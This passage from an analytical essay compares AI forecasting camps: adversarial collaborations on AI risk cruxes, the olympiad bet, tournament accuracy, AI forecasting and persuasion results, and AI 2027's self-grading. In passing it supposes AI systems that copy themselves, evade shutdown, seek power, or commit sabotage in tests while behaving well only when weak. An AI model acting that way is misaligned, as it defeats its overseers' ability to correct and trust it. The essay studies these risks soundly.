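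Narayanan agreed that significant transfer of this kind would count against his view. He also named or accepted several more specific observations:

- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant can send emails and book flights without special preparation, and works well enough that people want to use it.
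- Someone develops a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- Records from inside AI companies show staff rapidly deferring to AI on broad matters, with AI systems reaching the level of a team leader and handling purchasing decisions.

These are among the best signposts proposed for this dispute. The second includes a date, but it is a one-sided test. A reliable assistant by 2026 would have been strong evidence against Narayanan's view, but its absence would be little evidence against *AI 2027*, since the *AI 2027* team later said they wouldn't be very surprised to see AI fail at such errands at the end of 2029.

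Cotra was less specific about what would change her own mind. She suggested tests, and said that transparency about AI companies could show whether we are in the world she fears. She also described a range of possibilities, from a single brilliant algorithm to billions of data points for each job. She thought the data-heavy end would be safer because harms would appear in small forms first. This suggests that evidence of heavy data needs in every new field would reassure her, but she didn't say how much evidence she would need or by when.

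Both also made assumptions of the kind that Toner and colleagues describe. Cotra worried that companies were putting minimal effort into products and directing AI mainly at further research, so disappointing products would not count for much against her scenario. Narayanan thought that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't done enough of the right measurement. He also predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Yet when Cotra described companies deferring to their own systems, he said it would substantially change his views, so his prediction was less protected from contrary evidence than it first sounded.

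The test they most wanted, of whether a model can learn something new from a few examples, was also hard to build. The researcher must know that the model hadn't seen the material in training, and outsiders don't know what companies train on. Narayanan mentioned tests in which a model learns an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook, but Cotra had found them unsatisfying because the model didn't end up fluent.

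Narayanan thought forecasters concentrate too much on narrow yes-or-no questions. He proposed gathering a collection of indicators for each worldview and using human judgement to decide which worldview fits better. This would capture claims such as his speed limit, which no single question can express. But people judging after the event can use protective assumptions to defend their worldview, so both sides would need to write down beforehand how they expect each indicator to turn out and how much it should count.

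### Eight weeks and about 250 ideas

Two days, or one conversation, may have been too short. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much longer attempt, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence should change their minds.

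The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most worked on AI safety or related research. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute.

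The larger dispute was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them in response to outside events, as governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

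In a survey afterwards, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group had, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and asked for more careful forecasts on four. Each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the estimate that each person's answers implied if it did not happen. Here are the median answers for some of the questions that would resolve by 2030:

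| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if yes / no: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| The computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
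| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
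| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.)

A near-term disagreement can be large and still be useless as a crux. The two groups disagreed most about required testing, which one put at 80% and the other at 10%, but the median person in each group didn't expect the answer to change their forecast of catastrophe. More than half of each group also saw no link between the risk and economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of transformative AI. One reason was that 4% growth has happened before.

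The best crux for bringing the groups together was the top-row question of whether METR or a similar organisation would find these dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the capabilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The second outcome was more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by roughly one point, or about 5%.

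So the best crux would narrow the disagreement mostly if the capabilities did not appear, and only because the concerned side would worry a little less. The sceptics' estimates would change by few percentage points either way. If the capabilities appeared, their estimates would rise tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%.

Sceptics whose estimates are already near zero can't consistently expect new evidence to change them much. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks new evidence might raise it to 1%. The chance of that can't be more than 10%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The sceptics' modest expected updates therefore don't show that they were closed to evidence.

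For both groups, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and safety researchers for the concerned participants. This is sensible if those people would change their views only for good reasons, but someone still has to find the observation that would persuade the superforecasters. The question about safety researchers would also widen the gap between the groups on average, because the median sceptic would ignore the result.

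### A large disagreement about dates

The two groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being.

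The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. They also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues connect these differences to wider worldviews. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants had in mind the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

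The researchers give several possible reasons why questions resolving by 2030 explained so little. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100, the sceptics' low estimates left little room to move, and someone may yet think of better questions. People may also have pictured, and reacted to, different events when reading the same question. If told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a case that only technically met the wording.

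### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden change around the point when AI reaches human level, argued online with Paul Christiano, who expects more continuous progress. Christiano concentrated on describing what each of them believed so that they could find a near-term test to bet on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six very hard problems.

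In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. The post gives Yudkowsky's probability that AI would have the necessary technical capability by the end of 2025 as more than 16%.

They treated a win for Yudkowsky as worth one bit of credit, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8% and each doubling is worth one bit. If no AI had succeeded, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits, from the ratio of 92% to 84%. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, so the result they expected would barely have distinguished their views.

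In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold medal standard on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked under the same rules as the students. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

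Even this concrete question had gaps. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, someone suggested that solving the hardest problem might be more likely than winning gold, since some problems that defeat students are easy for machines. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, someone who appears to be Christiano wrote that people were confused about whether the deadline required AI to succeed by the end of 2025 or to be ready before that year's contest.

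The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about 2 to 1, but it is weaker evidence about their underlying dispute. A gold medal in 2025 shows that AI mathematics improved faster than Christiano expected, though steady but rapid progress could have produced it just as well as a sudden jump. Christiano had written in advance that a win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, roughly doubling the odds. He was treating the olympiad as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. The joint essay includes no such advance update for any of its shared forecasts.

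### Accuracy did not settle the long-term dispute

The olympiad also featured in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which 169 superforecasters and domain experts entered in 2022. It asked 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more:

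| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

(The first three are benchmarks, of mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects, and the understanding of long texts.)

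Here the groups did disagree about the near term, and the experts were less wrong. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but that would badly overstate the evidence, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models and are closer to one observation than to four.

The experts had also been more worried about AI in the long run. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction due to AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero, so the scores don't support the conclusion that faster progress has vindicated the experts' long-term worries.

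That comparison is an imperfect test of AI forecasting because the resolved questions also covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so a good overall score may reflect caution about hydrogen prices more than insight into AI. Many questions also concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. A score based only on AI questions might be more relevant, but it would rest on four closely related results, which is little evidence for judging anyone's view of 2100.

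### Late divergence, poor questions or protected views

If opposed forecasters agree about the near future and differ only later, their early forecasts should match. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* come fairly close to this. Most of their shared forecasts stop at 2029, while the median dates for strong AGI on the *AI 2027* side run from 2030 to 2035. But late divergence can't fully explain why opposed forecasters struggle to find near-term cruxes. In 2023, the sceptical and concerned groups gave very different forecasts for the years before 2030, and they still struggled to find cruxes because those differences had little bearing on their estimates for 2100.

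Poor questions were part of the problem. Rosenberg and colleagues think the wording spoiled some questions on topics that both groups considered important. Participants had about ten minutes for most questions, and the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together. That was a serious omission, since a sceptic who would dismiss one dangerous capability might react quite differently if AI also began improving its own efficiency a hundredfold. The joint essay doesn't list the questions that participants in the CSET workshop tried and rejected, so readers can't judge how good they were. Cotra and Narayanan found several promising observations in one conversation, which suggests that there were more to find.

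Toner and colleagues are right that people can protect these views from evidence, but both camps have remained open to it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or stopped being useful, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* moved its median dates back by two to four years in the months after publication, citing events and a better model. It kept the same mechanism, which may be quite reasonable after a few months. If the dates kept moving back at that rate, it would become harder to tell whether the forecasters were responding to evidence or protecting their view from it.

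Late divergence probably explains most of the failure to find near-term disagreements between the two best-known camps, but their published agreement is too vague to confirm this. All six authors could make it more precise with little effort by replacing "possible" with probabilities. Each could estimate how likely AI is to saturate the listed benchmarks by the end of 2027, and to book flights as reliably as a travel agent by the end of 2029, first assuming that their own view is right and then assuming that the other side's is. Matching estimates would show that the two camps agree about the near term, and a mismatch would be the kind of disagreement that the workshop was looking for.

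## Why do some AI forecasters decline to write rival scenarios?

In a guide on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they decline to write a scenario. They say the *AI 2027* team often asks them what they think the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look pretty much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and treats the lack of a concrete scenario as a flaw in Narayanan and Kapoor's framework.

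### A method that belongs to one side

Narayanan and Kapoor decline mainly because they think writing scenarios is meaningful only within the other side's worldview, in which technology largely determines what happens to society. On that view, a forecaster can predict what AI will be able to do and work out the social effects from there. Narayanan and Kapoor think these effects emerge from how people and technology interact, so nobody can derive them from the technology alone.

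They have some evidence for this. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a story called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about society, on the whole, got even the direction of change wrong. Kokotajlo has conceded the point.

They are even less willing to describe the distant future. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare the task to planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

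Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, answered them in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He complains that his team could never get them to say how likely transformative AI is by any given date. He guesses from the comparison with electricity that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. He argues that even a crisis that far off deserves some preparation now, and notes that doctors today wish earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics. His argument is a good reason to want dates, but it doesn't show that anyone can supply reliable ones.

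A stronger reply is that people can compare two views without either side writing a scenario. "Pretty much like 2025" is already a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could make it precise by giving probabilities for a few observations, such as the share of working hours that people spend using AI. They have partly done this for news about capabilities. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they warn readers not to become more confident in their framework because GPT-5 was disappointing, or less confident if there is a breakthrough tomorrow. In effect, they give such news a likelihood ratio close to 1, a claim that makes sense in either worldview.

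Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust probabilities for AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from. Alexander replies that forecasters have the same trouble with nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a less speculative risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. The objection is strongest for events like human extinction, where nobody can build a track record, and much weaker for questions that resolve within a year or two, because forecasters can learn from their scores.

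### Choices that people have yet to make

Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that people, institutions and governments can still bring about radically different futures, and they count *AI 2027* among the possibilities. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

Forecasters have good reason not to publish a single path when the future depends on choices people have not yet made. But a scenario can branch at a choice, as *AI 2027* does when a committee decides whether to slow AI development. A forecaster can also describe what would follow from each choice without predicting which one people will make. For example, she could estimate how quickly hospitals would adopt AI diagnosis if regulators required long trials and if they did not.

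A more serious problem is that the framework's advice makes it hard to test. If AI spread rapidly and did great harm, a critic could say that the framework had failed, but a defender could reply that people had ignored its advice. To prevent this, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say what they expect people to choose as well as what they recommend.

### Measuring the present first

The two camps disagree about the present as well as the future. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the effort people put into prediction will be wasted until they get better at measuring what is already happening. For example, the guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. These figures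 describe different uses, and neither shows how often doctors used AI or whether it changed a patient's treatment.

Better surveys would help, but they can't settle the dispute alone. Narayanan and Kapoor report that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence arrives, so the two camps also need to agree beforehand on how to interpret a given number.

They also disagree about whose behaviour to measure. Many of the essay's examples come from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and the adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, the government and the military. Slow adoption by hospitals is therefore weak evidence against his scenario. He expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome many of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.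 They reply that he has misidentified what their view depends on. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. A gradual start to self-improvement would fit both views, since Alexander also expects continuous growth, only extremely fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor are still willing to have their view tested. They have joined several efforts to find cruxes and indicators that could help decide between the worldviews. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into an early-warning system that reports when agents have crossed the capability thresholds for transforming a field. They accept that this would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. The thresholds would be most useful if Narayanan and Kapoor wrote down in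 advance how soon they expect real effects to follow.

### Can AI beat trained forecasters?

There is now some evidence on both of the predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor offered as tests. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly when they work in teams with simple automated tools.

Alexander saw no reason to put the limit of forecasting skill at the present human level. He argued that someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better polling or training can improve forecasts, so they never meant a fixed, biological limit. They meant that in forecasting, unlike in chess, a trained team with simple tools can extract almost everything useful from the data. Alexander's examples show that people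 could easily have misplaced the limit before, but they don't show that much room for improvement remains. He allows in a footnote that the limit could be exactly where forecasters are now.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on subjects such as data-centre rules, oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

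A result from earlier in the year matched the prediction more closely. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score was −1.25, where 0 means the teams did equally well. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03.

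| Part of the prediction | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Team test, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI clearly outperforms people | AI came first, second and fifth | People were slightly ahead |
| Trained people | Not necessarily | Ten professionals |
| Working in teams | Separate entrants | Metaculus combined their forecasts |
| Geopolitical events | Mixed subjects | Mixed subjects |

The Cup lasted only about four months, and luck can strongly affect the results of a single tournament with hundreds of entrants. It also gave the most points to forecasts that were closest for longest, which may favour a program that can update at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, likens such results to exhibition matches. It also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI was probably level with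 skilled forecasters on a separate set of questions in July.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, because it allows AI to match trained teams. But bots would also match those teams on the way to a clear lead, so the next few tests matter more than the last one. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, the bots' scores should instead level off near the professionals'. A ten-point bot lead in two successive tests using only geopolitical questions would be strong evidence against their claim.

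This is the kind of near-term disagreement that the CSET workshop had trouble finding. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that people who extrapolate trends have long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. He is more cautious about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions. Signposts depend on conditional forecasts, so a bot that wins the Cup might still be a poor judge of rival scenarios.

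The two sides would also have to agree on which tools people may use. Narayanan and Kapoor note that advances in AI can improve people's forecasts as well as the bots'. But if people may consult the bot they are competing against, AI can hardly ever win. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast forecasting with chess, where a player paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. This suggests a fairer test, in which researchers check whether trained forecasters who use a bot still beat the bot alone.

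### Can AI talk people into acting against their interests?

The other prediction makes the same claim about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

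People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, so this experiment did not test whether they would act against their interests. The fourth experiment came closer to testing that. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

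Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a £20 charity donation as too weak a test of self-interest, and in these experiments nobody could lose more than £1. The experiments therefore match the parts of the prediction about trained people and a meaningful advantage but hardly the part about self-interest, so they do not refute the prediction as worded.

The reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor said that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, but the experts in these conversations were not. Their essay also says that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks, but when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's messages about as short and slow as the coached debaters', its advantage over them disappeared. Without those restrictions, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

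Slow typing should count against the experts, because nobody who uses AI to persuade people would slow it down to be fair. A defender could still set it aside as a minor human weakness, since the essay leaves open how much to allow for weaknesses such as limited patience. There is a better defence. The prediction seems to allow simple tools, but the experts could not paste in prepared text. They were also typing to strangers, and might do better in person.

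The effects also faded over the next five to ten months, with AI's effect on opinions falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

To test the prediction as worded, researchers need a loss that benefits no good cause. They could offer people £20 and have persuaders try to talk those people into taking £10 instead, with nobody receiving the difference. If the persuaders succeeded, generosity could not easily explain the result.

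### An ending without a path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to commit to a sequence of events for a different reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, they predict that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they don't predict when or how. The book does contain one detailed story, but as an illustration.

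The principle is sound, because the probability of an ending is the total for all the paths that lead to it, and that total can be high even if every path is unlikely. If there are 20 equally likely paths and 19 end the same way, a forecaster can be 95% sure of the ending while giving each path only 5%. But it is hard to know that the 19 do end the same way. People know that ice cubes melt from having watched it happen many times. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, so confidence in the ending has to come from premises, such as that training gives AI goals its developers did not intend, and that people could not stop a system much more capable than themselves. If one premise is false, many of the paths could end differently.

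Researchers can find evidence about those premises before the end. If they learned to read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings, and kept finding the intended goals as systems became more capable, that would count against the first premise. Good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence, because a system might behave well only while it is too weak to gain from behaving badly.

If bad behaviour is evidence for the premise, good behaviour must be evidence against it. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of committing sabotage in a test if the premise is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Sabotage would then favour the premise by 4 to 1. The chance of no sabotage would be 80% if the premise is true and 95% if it is false, so a clean result would count against the premise by about 1.2 to 1. One clean result is weak evidence, but a long and varied series of them should lower a believer's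 confidence.

Yudkowsky's olympiad bet was a near-term test, but its result says little about whether superhuman AI would be fatal.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Planners at the oil company Shell wrote several futures and declined to say how likely each one was. Pierre Wack, who led this work in the early 1970s, was trying to change how managers saw the world more than to predict what would happen. Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, wrote in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that he left out probabilities because people would be tempted to take only the most probable scenario seriously. A company that did so before the 1973 oil shock might have planned only for steady growth.

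Strong inference is meant to shorten the list of scenarios, but a planner who wants the company to be ready for every future on the list loses a test of the company's plans each time one is removed. However, if planners don't assign probabilities to scenarios, they can't lower those probabilities in response to evidence, and a scenario may stay on the list for years after events have made it unlikely.

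Like Sober, planners can avoid part of the conflict by reporting how likely an observation would be under each scenario and leaving the starting odds to the managers. The managers will eventually need some odds to decide which precautions are worth their cost. A £1 million precaution that would prevent a £100 million loss pays for itself on average only if the chance of that loss is above 1%.

Wack was willing to argue against a scenario when he had grounds. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, he recalled telling managers that business as usual would take three miracles: companies would have to find improbable amounts of oil, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies. This was a judgement about probability, even without a number, because he objected that the scenario depended on several unlikely things at once.

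### One story told in detail

The *AI 2027* team put most of its effort into a single story, and its website gives practical reasons. Few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superhuman AI in concrete detail. Writing out the whole sequence made the team notice questions and connections it had missed. Specific predictions also let other people disagree publicly and check years later who was right. The team compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan.

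The story took a lot of work. The team wrote each period by asking what would happen next, discarded many drafts, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It then added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. To write an equally detailed rival with a different mechanism, the team would have had to repeat much of this work for a future it did not expect.

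Kokotajlo's 2021 story suggests that such detail can be worth the effort, at least for technical predictions. Its predictions about society were less accurate, which is a reason to be more careful with *AI 2027*'s predictions about governments and the public.

The effort of writing a full rival scenario doesn't justify having none. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, a short explanation of one plausible alternative was enough to undo the effect of explaining the first outcome. The team could write two pages about a world in which AI research meets a lasting bottleneck, and give probabilities for the same signposts in both worlds. Instead, it invited other people to write alternatives, which is reasonable because people who think a future is likely will probably describe it best. But this works only if those people accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known candidates, have declined.

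## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 say about the rivals?

In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team checked its story's predictions for 2025 against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

### How the team reached 65%

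The team gave each of 15 numerical predictions a multiplier for how fast events moved compared with the story, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast. They then sorted the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66% of the story's pace.

Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred its lower figure of 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as expected and would have dominated the result. This sensibly avoids counting similar observations several times, but it also means that the difference between 65% and 75% is not very meaningful.

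| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose by only 2.5 percentage points, while *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 13. Forecasters in a separate survey also predicted too high a score, 88% by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%. Because others made the same mistake, the error is weak evidence against *AI 2027* in particular.

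In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations keep the story's mechanism and only slow it down. The team's method allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has no test for deciding when they have.

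A score of 65% therefore can't show which rival is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor made no predictions for these measures to compare with the story's. If a forecaster who expects bottlenecks had predicted 60% of the story's pace on the same 15 measures, and one who expects a plateau had predicted 30%, the result would favour bottlenecks. It would not if the first forecaster had predicted 90%.

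If events don't keep pace with one scenario, that is also only weak evidence against the whole family of similar scenarios. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, and says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Even a forecaster who has the mechanism right should expect events to run slower than their median about half the time.

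### Why uplift scored only 17%

Steve Newman pointed out on his blog, Second Thoughts, that the team had scored uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up its own development, at only 17%. He thought this was the most important number and that the average obscured it, because benchmarks and data centres had scored higher.

Kokotajlo replied that the score was low mainly because the team now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the story. Uplift had since risen about as quickly as expected, but from a lower starting point.

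As an invented example, suppose the story put uplift at 1.20 in April 2025 and predicted 1.40 by the end of the year. The team later estimates that uplift was actually 1.05 in April and 1.23 in December. That is a rise of 0.18, or 90% of the predicted 0.20. But if the team measures from its original figure of 1.20, the rise is only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted rise.

Lifland made the same point, though he described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a score of 83%. He and Kokotajlo agree that 17% does not mean uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Newman added corrections to his post.

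Their explanation is fair, but the lower starting point still matters because the story's acceleration compounds. The team also has to estimate uplift, and Lifland calls the figure "an educated guess". A forecaster who can revise both the starting point and the latest value should be careful about treating the difference between them as a test.

The team lowered its estimate after METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, in which experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data were unreliable. Trials like this underestimate the benefit of AI tools if the programmers who gain most from them refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI.

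Surveys also have problems. In one survey cited in the grading, the median member of Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI doubled their coding speed. The team thinks this implies a much smaller speedup for AI research as a whole, because experiments still need scarce computing power. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that automated research posed little risk, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence. METR criticised its sample size, questions and framing, and noted earlier research showing that people struggle to estimate such things accurately.

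### Three curves through one history

METR's time horizons give forecasters a longer record than uplift measurements do, but several curves can fit it. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, the recent trend looked much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that revision, puts growth at ten-fold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

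Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of 10 minutes at the start of a period and 10.7 hours two years later. A forecaster could draw these three curves through both points:

- **Exponential.** The horizon doubles every four months.
- **Faster than exponential.** The first doubling takes about five months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
- **Levelling off.** Growth is nearly exponential at first, but the horizon approaches a ceiling of 40 hours.

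| Month | Faster than exponential | Exponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58 minutes | 80 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 24 | 10.7 hours | 10.7 hours | 10.7 hours |
| 36 | 489 hours | 85 hours | 31 hours |
| 48 | 13 million hours | 683 hours | 39 hours |

After 12 months, the exponential and levelling curves differ by only 10 minutes, much less than the likely error in a real measurement. But a year after the last observation, the highest forecast is 16 times the lowest. The forecaster needs another reason to choose between the forecasts, such as a view about what causes the growth.

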